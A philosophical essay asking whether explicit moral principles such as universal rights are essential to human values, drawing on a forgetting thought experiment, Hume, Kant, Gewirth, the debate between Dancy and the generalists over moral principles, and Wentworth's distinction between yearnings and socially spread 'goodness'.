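# Are Explicit Moral Principles, Such as Universal Rights, Essential to Human Values?

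## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Universal rights are claims that every person has against everyone else, whatever their country, rank or usefulness. Constitutions and international declarations state such rights as general principles, and many people who have never read a constitution would agree that there are things no one may do to anyone. Some philosophers and historians think these principles are central to what human beings value. Others think they came from particular religions, revolutions and legal traditions, and that a different history might never have produced them.

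A thought experiment makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose everyone forgets the sentence "all persons have equal rights", along with every paraphrase of it and every argument for it, and all written records of these disappear. People keep their emotions and their knowledge of ordinary facts, such as that a foreigner feels a burn just as they do. Would they arrive at the sentence again?

People would also have to forget part of history, since anyone who remembered that the French National Assembly declared the rights of man in 1789 would recover the principle at once. They would keep their emotions, which include contempt, pride and the pleasure of giving orders as well as pity. Those emotions might not stay the same, however. A reader commenting on Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that people owe most of their empathy to generations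 of moral teaching, and that this empathy would probably fade if the teaching stopped. If that is right, removing the principles would eventually change the feelings too.

The nearest published precedent is a test that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Truly Part of You* (2007), which asks whether you could regenerate a belief if someone deleted it from your mind. He adapted it from a criticism of early AI programs, in which programmers gave data structures names like "happiness" and credited the programs with knowing what happiness was. A person who has only heard from a physicist that light is waves could not regenerate that belief and would have to ask again. A person who knows geometry could probably prove the Pythagorean theorem again after losing the proofs. Losing the theorem itself is a deeper deletion, because the person would first have to notice that there was something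 to prove. Losing the notion of proof, which somebody once had to invent, is deeper still.

Equal rights could fall anywhere on this scale. They might be like the theorem, which anyone with the right materials can work out. They might be like the Spanish word for "desk", which, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, nobody can derive from anything. Or they might be like the notion of proof, which people can reach only if someone notices something that whole civilisations had missed. A principle of that last kind is recoverable, meaning that people could arrive at it again from emotion, true beliefs and reflection, but they might not do so for a thousand years.

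### Three meanings of "essential"

The claim that universal principles are essential to human values can mean three different things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The claim may be that principles are constitutive of values, meaning that they are part of the values themselves, so a person who lost the principle would have different values. A hospital administrator might order her waiting list by need and turn down a donor who wants to jump it, because she thinks every patient has an equal claim. She would say that if she lost this principle, she would care about something different. She can believe this and still think that slavery ended because of revolts and falling profits, and that talk of rights only followed. She can also feel sure that if she forgot her principle, she would work it out again within a year.

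A historian might hold instead that principles were causally necessary for moral change. On this view, no parliament would have voted to end slavery without a demand short enough to print on a petition. The historian may also think that the petitioners cared only about the suffering and used the principle to get strangers to act together. They may also expect that any society with printing presses and ordinary sympathy would eventually come up with the same slogan.

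Another claim is that a principle, once lost, cannot be recovered. That would make it irreplaceable, as a lost folk song is, but one of the other claims is needed to show that it is important. A sceptic could argue that the idea of equal rights came from an unrepeatable mixture of Roman law and Christian theology, so its loss would be permanent. The sceptic could still think the loss would hardly matter, because people recited the idea without much caring about it and slavery ended for economic reasons.

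The forgetting experiment is directly relevant only to recovery. The sentence could return after three centuries even if the people who lived in between had different values from ours, and if it never returned, that would not show that anyone had valued it in the first place.

### Rights and who holds them

An explicit principle is a general moral rule that people can state in words and apply to new cases, such as "No one may own another person." A mother's horror at the sale of her own child is a reaction to one case rather than a principle, though it might lead her to one.

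Some moral principles concern rights and some do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) follows the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who broke rights down into four elements. The most familiar is the claim. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. Slavery shows why the words "to A" matter. A master who thought cruelty to slaves was a sin accepted a duty not to be cruel to them, but he could think he owed that duty to God and that the slaves had no claim on him.

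A claim to wages has one holder and one person who must pay. A child's claim against abuse needs no contract, and every other person has a duty to respect it. A universal right also holds against everyone, but every member of some class has it. To state such a right fully, one has to say who holds it, whom they hold it against, and what it is a right to.

Hohfeld's other elements are the privilege (having no duty to refrain from something), the power (being able to change someone's rights or duties) and the immunity (others' lacking that power over you). Ownership combines these with the claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the owner of a computer may use it, has a claim that others leave it alone, has the power to lend, sell or abandon it, and has an immunity against others doing so. Legal slavery gave owners these same rights over human beings. A law against beating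 slaves limits the owner's privilege of use but not the power to sell. Abolitionism demands an end to slavery as an institution, which means removing all of the owner's rights over the slave. A society can therefore preach kindness to slaves for centuries without coming any closer to abolition.

Human rights are the best-known universal rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* quotes the philosopher James Nickel's 1992 definition of them as basic moral guarantees that people allegedly have "simply because they are people", whether or not any legal system recognises them. If rights exist independently of recognition, everyone would still have equal rights the morning after forgetting them, without knowing it. The experiment puts in doubt only people's grasp of the principle and their attachment to it.

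Many defenders of human rights hold a weaker view than the popular idea that no one may ever violate a right. Some rights lapse during an emergency, and convicted criminals lose their freedom of movement. The philosopher James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, called rights "resistant to trade-offs, but not too resistant".

That encyclopedia entry also leaves open whether the holders are all living humans or all living persons. Sentient beings can feel, while sapient beings can reason and reflect on themselves. A mouse is sentient but, on most accounts, not sapient. A newborn baby is human and sentient but cannot yet reason. A principle about "all humans" therefore covers a different group from one about "all sapient beings" or "all sentient beings", and a person who sincerely says "everyone" may never have considered which group they mean.

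### Desires and commitments

"Values" is just as ambiguous. Wentworth uses the word for what a person desires, and suggests identifying values by imagining something and noticing whether it brings a feeling of yearning. A commenter replied with a counterexample. He has considered and endorses the value "help sick friends", but when he imagines buying the groceries and driving them over, he feels annoyance rather than yearning. He uses "value" to mean a commitment that a person endorses on reflection, whatever they feel at the time.

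Part of the dispute about constitutive principles depends on this choice of meaning. If values are endorsed commitments, then a person who has committed herself to the rule that no one may own another has a principle among her values almost by definition. If values are desires, the answer is less clear. She might want the rule itself upheld, even when an enslaved person seems content, or she might want only that people not suffer and use the rule as a rough guide. Two people may therefore disagree about whether principles are part of human values because one is talking about desires and the other about commitments.

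### From "is" to "ought"

The people in the thought experiment keep all the facts, but they may not be able to deduce the missing principle from them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason for doubt in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals start with statements about what is, establishing "the being of a God" or making observations about human affairs, and then switch without notice to statements about what ought to be. Hume argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers give no reason for it.

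Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), reads this as a point of logic. On this reading, the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything substantive that is missing from its premises. The premise "selling this child will cause her mother lasting grief" does not logically entail that the trader ought not to sell her. That conclusion requires a bridging premise, such as "no one ought to cause such grief for money". Religious arguments have the same gap. "God made all nations of one blood" does not imply that anything is forbidden without a further premise about how people ought to treat their relations.

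Adding facts about people's emotions does not close the gap, because "this sale horrifies us" is also a statement of fact. But people can reach principles without deducing them. Hume thought that people feel moral distinctions. He wrote that you can examine a wilful murder from every side and not find its vice until you look into your own breast and find a sentiment of disapproval. As Pigden explains, Hume then defined virtue by what people approve of when they are informed and unbiased, which turns moral questions into questions about human nature. Idealisation theories similarly appeal to what someone would value with full information and clear thinking. So the gap rules out deducing the principle from the facts, but leaves open whether people would recover it by feeling and reflecting.

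Some philosophers have concluded from Hume's remark that moral judgments only express attitudes or give commands and cannot be true. Pigden rejects this inference. In any subject, the conclusion of a valid argument cannot introduce content that its premises lack, and this rule is enough to explain the gap between "is" and "ought." For example, "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logic alone. The argument also needs a premise saying what "bachelor" means, but nobody concludes from this that marriage is a matter of opinion.

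### Origins and truth

A principle is contingent if people's holding it depends on events that could have gone otherwise. A contingent principle need not be false or arbitrary, but people tend to be unsettled when they discover that a cherished belief is contingent. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, calls this unease genealogical anxiety and finds an early instance in the Greek philosopher Xenophanes. He observed that Greeks picture gods with human bodies and that horses, if they could paint, would paint gods like horses. Even if he was right, the gods might really have human bodies. Concluding that a belief must be false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Srinivasan notes that a critic could say people think in terms of equality and human rights only because of their training, but it would not follow from this that claims about equality and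 human rights are false.

A belief's origin can still matter, however. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) discusses Freud's theory that belief in God grew out of repressed guilt over a primeval crime. Few scientists accept the theory, but if it were true it would undermine the belief, because guilt is what the philosopher Guy Kahane calls an "off-track process", one that does not respond to whether there is a God. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) shows the limits of this kind of argument. A belief that came from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, may well be unjustified, but that does not make it false, since the toy is right about half the time. To infer from a belief's origin that it is false, one would need a source that produces more errors than truths, and such sources are rare.

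It is harder to say what the origin of a moral belief is. Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because of her education. She answers that her feminism rests on reflection about women's experiences, and she argues that there is no neutral way to decide between the two descriptions. The forgetting experiment helps somewhat in choosing between them. If people without the teaching would reach equal rights again by reflection, "they believe it only because someone taught them" is a poor description. If they would not, the critic's description looks better, though this counts against the belief's justification and leaves open whether it is true. Reaching the principle again would not prove it true either, because a whole species can share a bias.

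### Why slavery is the test case

No one can settle the question by experiment, so the argument has to rely on history, usually the history of slavery. Most large societies accepted slavery for most of recorded history, but almost no one now defends it, and few moral opinions have reversed so completely. The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both prohibit it.

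Societies that accepted slavery had the ordinary human emotions. Their members loved their children and resented insults, and many of them shared a house with slaves and could see what slavery did. These societies are the closest historical match to a population that has the emotions but lacks the explicit principle. The match is imperfect because many slaveholders also held false beliefs about the people they owned, such as that some human beings are slaves by nature, whereas the people in the thought experiment have their facts right.

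## The case that principles are part of what people value

A judge may be fond of a defendant and still send him to prison, and a nurse may look after a patient she cannot stand as carefully as she does her other patients. If asked why, they would probably cite a rule, such as that the law is the same for everybody. Anyone who thinks stated principles merely report feelings has to explain why these people's principles conflict with their feelings.

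### Dignity and price

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), distinguished two kinds of worth, price and dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can. Skill and hard work have a market price, since an employer can hire another skilled worker. Wit and a lively imagination have an affective price, because people enjoy them without needing them. Keeping promises and "benevolence from principle (not from instinct)" have an inner worth that nothing can replace, as does humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

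Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to reason and to set oneself goals, so the term covers every rational being, human or not. His formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, always as an end and "never merely as means". The word "merely" leaves room for a passenger to use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, because the driver has agreed to the fare and has his own reasons for making the trip. A borrower who promises to repay money without intending to uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not agree to what the borrower is really doing. Kant thought the violation was even clearer when someone attacks another person's freedom or property. Slave markets are an obvious case, since they put a price on people and let a buyer who loses one slave replace him with another.

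Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is a status rather than a very great value. Having this status makes someone a member of the group for whom one's rules of action have to hold. Statuses do not add up across people. If each person simply had an enormous value instead, five people would be worth more than one, and a surgeon might have good reason to kill one patient and give his organs to five others.

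Kant denied that feelings could support such a principle, because a duty has to hold for every rational being and a rule that rests on "certain feelings and propensities" cannot bind someone who lacks them. He also thought that people accept the moral law even while they break it. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it still wants other people to keep their promises, since otherwise nobody would lend to him, but he makes an exception for himself.

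This is weaker evidence than Kant supposed. A thief who locks his own door also wants other people to be honest, but perhaps only because their thefts would cost him money. A borrower who gets away with his lie and still thinks he did wrong is better evidence, because he has nothing more to gain from the rule.

Kant held that moral concepts originate in reason, as much in the most ordinary person's as in a philosopher's. If so, the people in the forgetting experiment could use reason to rediscover the principle they had lost, without needing their emotions. But Kant then has to explain why so many intelligent people defended slavery.

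Kant also sketched a possible argument for the principle. Each person necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being does the same on the same ground, so the principle holds for all of them. At this stage of the book, he called the claim about other rational beings a postulate and left its defence for later.

### Gewirth's derivation of universal rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to turn a similar line of thought into a proof in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* lays out the argument as a series of judgments that anyone who acts at all must make, on pain of contradiction:

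1. "I am acting for a purpose that I think good." Here "good" means only "worth achieving". A burglar thinks this of his burglary.
2. "My freedom and well-being are necessary goods." A mountaineer and a tomato grower need different equipment, but neither can succeed at anything without control over their own behaviour, or without life, health and the other general conditions of successful action.
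3. "I must have freedom and well-being."
4. "Other people should not interfere with my having them."
5. "I have rights to freedom and well-being."
6. "All agents have rights to freedom and well-being." My only ground for claiming the rights was that I am an agent with purposes, and every other agent can say the same.

The right to well-being covers food and shelter, protection against theft and broken promises, and the education and income that help people achieve more. Agents also have to help others who cannot secure these goods for themselves, if they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves.

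Because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", Gewirth started from evaluations that agents already make and asked what else these commit them to. He avoided arguing that people have rights because they are agents, since that would derive a moral conclusion from a plain fact. His conclusion, strictly, is that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have rights. He thought this was enough for practical purposes, because nobody can have a better reason to follow a principle than that denying it would be self-contradictory.

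The contested step is from needing something to having a right to it. When the agent concludes "I must have freedom and well-being", she has said only what she needs. A right, as Hohfeld analysed it, involves a duty that other people owe to her. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (Bauhn, 2024) quotes the philosopher Christopher McMahon, who found it "mysterious" how an agent's judgment that her freedom is necessary could show that anyone else has a reason to protect it.

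Gewirth defends the step by arguing that an agent who denied having the right would be saying that others may acceptably take her freedom away. She cannot say this, because all her purposes depend on her freedom. But "acceptable" can mean either tolerable to someone or morally permissible. A soldier in a trench finds his own death unacceptable in the first sense, and will do everything he can to prevent it. He may still think that the man shooting at him does nothing wrong and would not violate his rights by killing him.

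The British philosopher R. M. Hare objected that if I say other people "prudentially" ought to do something, I must mean that it is in their interest, and leaving me free may not be. Gewirth replied that Hare "puts the word 'prudentially' in the wrong place". The agent speaks out of concern for her own interests when she says that other people ought to leave her alone. This correction is fair, but it does not answer McMahon, because it explains why she makes the demand but not why anyone should think they have a duty to meet it.

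James Sterba objects to the final step. If every agent has a merely prudential right to freedom, it follows only that each ought to look after their own freedom. Similarly, two runners in a race each ought to try to win, but neither has a duty to let the other win.

Bauhn replies that these critics overlook what prudence involves. A prudent person knows her goals will change, so she wants to protect her ability to pursue any goal over her whole life. She comes to think of herself as an agent in general rather than as a carpenter or a book collector, and from that standpoint she has to recognise every other agent's rights. Bauhn explains well why someone would care about freedom as such. However, a far-sighted dictator could also want to protect his own freedom for life, and he might conclude only that he needs tighter security. To get from there to recognising other people's rights, he would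 have to think that his own need puts others under a duty, which is the step McMahon doubted. Beyleveld (1991) rebuilt the argument to meet all the criticisms published by then and blamed the resistance to it on misunderstanding, but the disagreement has continued for decades since.

Part of Gewirth's argument survives the objections. Anyone who claims a right must extend it to everyone who has the feature on which he bases it. If a man tells a pickpocket "you can't treat a person like that", his ground applies equally to people he dislikes. He could avoid committing himself to anything about other people by saying only "I want my wallet back", or he could claim a right on a narrower ground, as a medieval lord did when he claimed his rights as a lord. The argument therefore shows that people are inconsistent if they claim rights as persons while denying them to other persons, but not that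 anyone must claim rights on that ground.

If the whole derivation worked, people in the forgetting experiment could recover universal rights just by acting and thinking consistently. Since it has a gap, they would also need the idea that others *owe* them something, and their needs and logic alone do not supply that idea. Even a sound proof would show only what people are logically committed to, and someone can be committed to a principle without caring about it. Gewirth himself did not think logic was enough to move people, and wrote in an early work, quoted by Bauhn, that "reason of itself moves nothing".

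### What a principle adds to a feeling

Suppose Marta employs a housekeeper from abroad, Lina, and locks away Lina's passport so that she cannot leave before her contract ends. Ruth, who lives next door, has been Marta's friend for years. She hardly knows Lina and finds her sullen, but she believes that no one may stop another adult from leaving a job.

If Ruth went by her sympathy for Marta, she would probably say nothing, or she might help look for Lina if Lina ran away. But her principle covers Lina whether Ruth likes her or not, and it will cover the next housekeeper, whom Ruth has never met. So she tells Marta to give the passport back, though she does not enjoy the conversation.

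Lina can use the principle too. If she could appeal only to feelings, she would have to make Marta pity her, and Marta could decide how much pity to feel. With a general rule, she can say that Marta has no right to keep the passport, and she can say the same to the police or to a lawyer who feels nothing for either woman. People with little power often cannot count on the sympathy of the powerful. A rule that the powerful have publicly accepted gives others a standard to hold them to.

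The principle also exposes an inconsistency. Marta once worked overseas herself, and she was furious when her employer kept her passport. When Ruth reminds her, Marta answers that she paid for Lina's flight, but Ruth points out that Marta's employer had paid for hers too. Marta now has to find another difference between the cases, give back Lina's passport, or admit that her old employer was within his rights. She can resent what happened to her and feel comfortable about what she is doing to Lina without contradicting herself, until she says what was wrong with the first case.

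Marta could restore consistency by deciding that her old employer had done nothing wrong. The demand for consistency gives her a reason to revise her views but doesn't determine which one to change. In practice few people are willing to give up their own grievances, which is a large part of why arguments of this kind are persuasive.

Most of this shows that principles are useful, and a person can find a tool useful without valuing it for its own sake. Ruth's behaviour gives a stronger reason to count the principle among her values, because the principle doesn't match how she feels about Lina and Marta. Someone who identifies values with feelings, as Wentworth does, can reply that Ruth must have some other feeling that outweighs her affection for Marta, such as a wish to be fair. She may well have that wish, but it is a wish to apply the same rule to people she likes and people she does not.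 Nobody can say what Ruth wants without stating the rule, so if she forgot the rule she would no longer want the same thing. For people like Ruth, principles are part of their values even if every value involves a desire. Experiments on moral reasoning could show how many people are like her.

### Dancy's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that a morally good person would not need principles, a view he calls particularism and sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. The boldest version is that no moral principles are defensible. The more cautious version, which he considers the strongest defensible one, is that there may be some, but good moral thinking does not depend on them. He compares principles to crutches, which a morally sensitive person would not need and which may even lead people into error.

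Dancy distinguishes two ways of understanding a principle such as "keep your promises". If the principle is absolute, breaking a promise is always wrong. But sometimes a person can keep one promise only by breaking another, and two absolute principles that require opposite things in the same case cannot both be true. If the principle is contributory, the fact that an action breaks a promise always counts against it, but other considerations may outweigh that fact. Contributory principles are much harder to refute, and the British philosopher W. D. Ross defended a list of them in 1930.

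Dancy argues against them by defending what he calls the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing or count against it in another. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it if you are protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. It is considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but if he is sweating because he is torturing a prisoner, his sweat gives you no reason to wipe it.

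The passport case can change in the same way. Suppose a court takes the passport of a man awaiting trial for fraud. Keeping Lina's passport is wrong because it stops her from leaving, but stopping the defendant from leaving is the court's reason for keeping his.

Defenders of principles naturally want to write the exceptions into the rule, so that no one may keep another adult's passport unless a court has ordered it. Dancy replies that this confuses reasons with what he calls enabling conditions, which allow a reason to count without being reasons themselves. Lina's wish to go home is a reason to give back her passport. The absence of a court order is an enabling condition, since nobody returns a passport *because* no court has ordered them to keep it. As defenders add exceptions, the rule becomes a guarantee that there is a reason somewhere among its conditions, and Dancy sees no need for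 that guarantee.

He also denies that particularists have to be inconsistent or unable to learn. Beliefs are consistent if they can all be true together, and he thinks moral consistency requires nothing more. People learn from experience what sort of difference a feature can make, just as a competent speaker knows the many uses of the word "and" without a single definition. Someone who has seen what confiscated passports do to housekeepers will know what to look for when she meets a fisherman whose captain has taken his passport.

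If Dancy is right, good moral judgment is possible without principles, so a person can have good values that include no principles. Ruth's values would still include one. Dancy might think she would be better off without it, but he would then be criticizing her values, and so accepting that the principle is one of them.

### The generalist replies

Philosophers who defend moral principles in this debate call themselves generalists. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two of the most prominent, survey the arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Their first reply is that holism is compatible with principles, because a feature's significance can change from case to case according to a rule. For example, Kant arguably held the general principle that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when the happiness and the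 way of getting it are morally permissible. This principle is holist because happiness counts for nothing in other cases.

Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, agrees, and finds the point so obvious that he suspects Dancy has another target. He suggests that Dancy mainly objects to a theory about where reasons come from. On this theory, which resembles Ross's view, nothing can be a reason unless some features are reasons in themselves, whatever the circumstances. Schroeder thinks one can reject the theory and keep exceptionless generalisations, because a rule can describe how reasons vary with circumstances.

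Ridge and McKeever, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), go further and argue that if moral knowledge and practical wisdom are possible, people can and should codify all of morality in a manageable set of principles, though nobody has done so yet. People make sound moral judgments with limited information. Ridge and McKeever argue that people could do this only if moral reasons followed a pattern, with a limited number of features that can be reasons and a limited number of conditions that can defeat them. A person with complete practical wisdom, who could judge any new case correctly, would have to know the whole pattern, at least implicitly.

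Schroeder is not convinced. People who have seen a hundred white swans may reasonably infer that all swans are white, and it is far from clear that they need a true principle linking samples to conclusions. Almost anything can support or undermine a factual belief, yet people still know things. He also doubts that anyone has to believe in a person who could judge every possible case. These are good reasons to doubt that all of morality fits into a short code. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that a few rules, such as the one against keeping people captive, are true and worth having.

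The practical arguments are closer to what Ruth and Lina need. One concerns special pleading, in which people sincerely persuade themselves that their own case is different. McKeever and Ridge explain in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that someone can adopt a principle before her own interests are at stake, and that if she has announced it publicly, making an exception for herself will look like a lack of commitment. Marta would have found it easier to condemn keeping passports before she had a housekeeper. Dancy's remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. He admits that this can fail and points out that principles can fail too.

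Generalists think his advice is unrealistic, given how good people are at deceiving themselves. McKeever and Ridge cite research from other fields in which fixed rules often did better than expert judgment, including comparisons of clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. The evidence is suggestive, but predictions eventually turn out right or wrong, whereas there is no agreed way to score moral judgments. Particularists worry that people who rely on rules become inflexible and force complicated situations into familiar categories.

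Another argument is that principles make people predictable. Before she leaves home, Lina needs to know whether her employer will let her go, and a promise to judge the matter on its merits later will not reassure her much. Dancy answers that people who judge case by case can be predictable too. The argument is also awkward for generalists who defend rules with many exceptions, because each exception makes behaviour harder to predict.

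The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that people need publicly statable principles to hold each other accountable, and that holding each other accountable is a way of showing respect. Particularists reply that people can hold each other accountable by discussing the reasons in the case at hand. Lina could tell Marta that she wants to go home and that Marta is stopping her. This might work with Marta, but it is less likely to work with a ministry that holds thousands of workers' passports, since the ministry will not consider each worker's reasons separately.

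### Rights as default rules

Many philosophers on both sides accept a compromise in which a principle is a default that holds unless something defeats it. Dancy himself has suggested that some features have a default status. Pain, for example, needs no further explanation for being bad, only for not being bad. Schroeder points to Jeff Horty's use of formal logic to show how general rules can govern defaults, including how one default defeats another and how circumstances strengthen or weaken a reason. In Horty's model, the variations Dancy describes follow from rules.

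Rights fit this model well. If Lina has a default right to leave, she does not have to prove in each new case that her freedom matters, and Marta must give a reason for stopping her. The court that takes the defendant's passport has such a reason and must state it. A default right differs from an absolute one only in that it can sometimes be overridden, and many defenders of human rights already think of rights this way.

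Some defaults may have no exceptions. Ravi Thakral, whose work McKeever and Ridge discuss, compares moral principles to general statements such as "tigers have stripes", which remains true even though an albino tiger may have none. "Stealing is wrong" likewise has many exceptions, but "torturing babies just for fun is wrong" is more like "in chess, bishops move diagonally", which has none. The rule that no one may own another person could also have no exceptions. A court can have good reasons to detain someone, but it is hard to think of a good reason to make that person someone else's property, to be sold or inherited.

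If freedom is only a default, a slaveholder can accept that people should normally be free and still claim an exception for those he considers slaves by nature. A universal right rules this out because it belongs to every person and allows no exceptions for kinds of people. A court may keep a man's passport because of what he is accused of doing, but Marta may not keep Lina's on the grounds that Lina is a foreigner. Dancy's examples show that the weight of a reason can change with the circumstances, but they do not support the slaveholder's idea that freedom matters less for some kinds of people.

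## The case that values are feelings and principles are social messages

Hume thought that no principle could move a person who did not already care about something. Kant, writing about forty-five years later, thought that people could act on a principle out of respect for it, whatever they felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* attributes to Hume the theses that reason is the "slave of the passions" and cannot motivate anyone alone, and that some virtues, including justice, are artificial, that is, dependent on human conventions. Both theses fit his view that people feel moral distinctions, as in his example of the wilful murder.

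### Hume on what moves people

In *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, the opening part of the *Treatise*'s third book, Hume argued that moral judgments do not come from reason alone. He reasoned that moral judgments affect what people do, as when someone walks away from a profitable deal because she thinks it dishonest, while reason alone never does.

Hume argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. It can compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and work out matters of fact, such as what causes what. A merchant may add up his accounts correctly, but the total changes what he does only if he wants to settle his debts. The news that a well is poisoned stops a thirsty man from drinking if he wants to live, but his enemy might use the same news to kill him. Hume added that a passion is not a belief, so it cannot be true or false and no argument can refute it. People can criticise a passion for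 resting on a mistake, as when someone fears a rope because he thinks it is a snake. Where there is no mistake, Hume thought it would not be contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

Philosophers have attacked both premises. A doctor with severe depression may judge that she ought to answer a patient's letter and feel no inclination to do it. If that is possible, moral judgments might be ordinary beliefs, which reason can produce and which move only people who want to do what is right. Kantians deny that reason alone cannot motivate. They would say that recognizing Lina's claim to her passport can itself make Ruth want to help. Followers of Hume can reply that Ruth may already have wanted to be fair. Since anyone can posit such a wish after the fact, her behaviour does not show which side is right.

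Evidence about people who lack ordinary sympathy comes closer to a test of this view. *Response to nostalgebraist*, an online essay arguing that no moral facts exist independently of what people care about, reports that attempts to persuade sociopaths to be kind because it is right have failed. These attempts mostly taught them to manipulate others better, while appeals to their interest in staying out of prison did some good. Hume would predict this result, but the evidence is thin because the essay relies on a recollection of a popular book. A Kantian could also reply that sociopaths don't understand moral claims. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists have tried to measure how far moral judgment follows feeling in ordinary people.

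Hume thought that moral judgments involve reasoning as well as feeling. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he acknowledged that people argue about right and wrong in ordinary life, which suggests that reason plays a part. He held that people first reason to establish the facts and draw comparisons, and that a sentiment then determines their verdict. He also knew that sympathy, the capacity to share other people's feelings, is stronger towards people nearby. A man may feel more affection for a loyal servant than for Brutus, the Roman republican hero, without thinking the servant the better man. Hume thought that people correct for distance by judging characters from a standpoint they can share with others. So even in his theory, people cannot tell whether an act is wrong just by checking how it makes them feel at that moment.

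### Justice as a convention

Feelings of this kind explain why people admire kindness, but Hume saw that they do not explain why people respect property or repay loans. It is often in a borrower's interest to keep the money. Kindness towards the lender will not always move the borrower to repay, because the lender may be a miser or an enemy. A general concern for humanity might, but Hume denied that people have any such passion as "the love of mankind, merely as such". If he was right, no natural feeling extends to everyone, as a universal right does.

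Hume concluded that people had invented justice. Goods are scarce and easy to carry off, and most people are generous mainly to their family and friends, so everyone gains if they all leave one another's possessions alone. Nobody has to propose this arrangement, just as two men rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything. Hume thought that languages and money developed in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* describes the same kind of process behind the rules for property, promises and allegiance to government.

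On Hume's account, people at first keep the rules out of self-interest. In a large society a single theft does little damage to the system, and people easily lose sight of what they gain from the system. But they still resent thieves who rob them, and through sympathy they share the resentment of other victims, so they come to disapprove of theft as such. Parents and politicians strengthen this feeling, but Hume thought they could not have created it from nothing, since "nature must furnish the materials". The feeling is also about the rule rather than each case. Returning a fortune to a miser may do no good, but people approve of it because it belongs to a practice they value.

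Hume also held that an action gets its merit from the motive behind it, and many readers doubt that he could consistently say this about honesty, for which he had found no natural motive. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014) surveys their explanations. Marcia Baron argues that Hume was passing on a noble lie, because he thought justice was not really a virtue but wanted people to keep believing it was. On her reading, talk of justice is a useful message that people do well to spread whether or not it is true. David Gauthier thinks the account commits Hume to an error, and suspects that Hume realised this and hid it. Others, including Stephen Darwall, think Hume must have quietly dropped or limited one of his commitments.

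A more serious problem for universal rights is who belongs to the convention. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagined rational creatures who live among human beings but are too weak ever to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige people to treat them gently, but justice would not apply to them and they could have no rights or property. Slaveholders who preached kindness but denied that slaves had any claim on them took the same position. A convention based on mutual advantage gives the strong little reason to include people who cannot hurt them and have nothing to offer that the strong could not take by force.

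### Wentworth's distinction

Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* is the clearest recent statement of the contrast between feelings and social messages. He identifies his values by what he yearns for, and they include a mathematical theory of how minds work, a great night of dancing, physically fighting with friends, and sitting alone on his balcony looking at the city.

He learned about "goodness" differently, from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films that told him it was good to share, follow rules and not pick his nose. He calls goodness a "memetic egregore", roughly a body of ideas that spreads from person to person as if it had a life of its own. "Don't steal" spreads because everyone is better off when other people obey it. Rules about cleanliness come mainly from people who feel disgust strongly and want others to be less gross. Respect for elders makes children easier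 to manage, and some messages spread for political reasons. A message can spread for any of these reasons without matching what its hearers want.

What most people yearn for overlaps in places with what they call good. Loving connection, such as the bond between a parent and a child, is a large part of both. But people mostly cannot choose what they yearn for, so when the two conflict, the social message about what is good rarely removes the desire. Wentworth's main example is a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. He is still attracted to men, but he also feels ashamed of it, or hides it and feels alone.

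Wentworth does not advise people to do whatever they feel like. He imagines a man called Albert who throws out goodness and consults only his feelings at the moment of decision. Albert might cheat people whenever it is convenient and then find that nobody trusts him, or go broke because he never thinks ahead. Wentworth appeals to Chesterton's fence, the maxim that one should not pull down a fence before finding out why somebody put it up. People have passed on rules about goodness for a long time, and anyone who wants to satisfy their own values in the long run will have to follow many of them. He thinks people should drop the rest once they have checked which rules are useful.

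Wentworth's follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), compares this with old debates about religion. Believers used to argue that societies work better when most people are Christians. An atheist could accept this and still deny that anyone must take the whole Bible, including the massacre at Jericho, to keep the rules against theft and murder. A reader, Trinley Goldenberg, doubted that people can pick out the good parts so easily, arguing that existing moral systems survived because they were good at spreading and that rules chosen only for their merits would have to compete with them.

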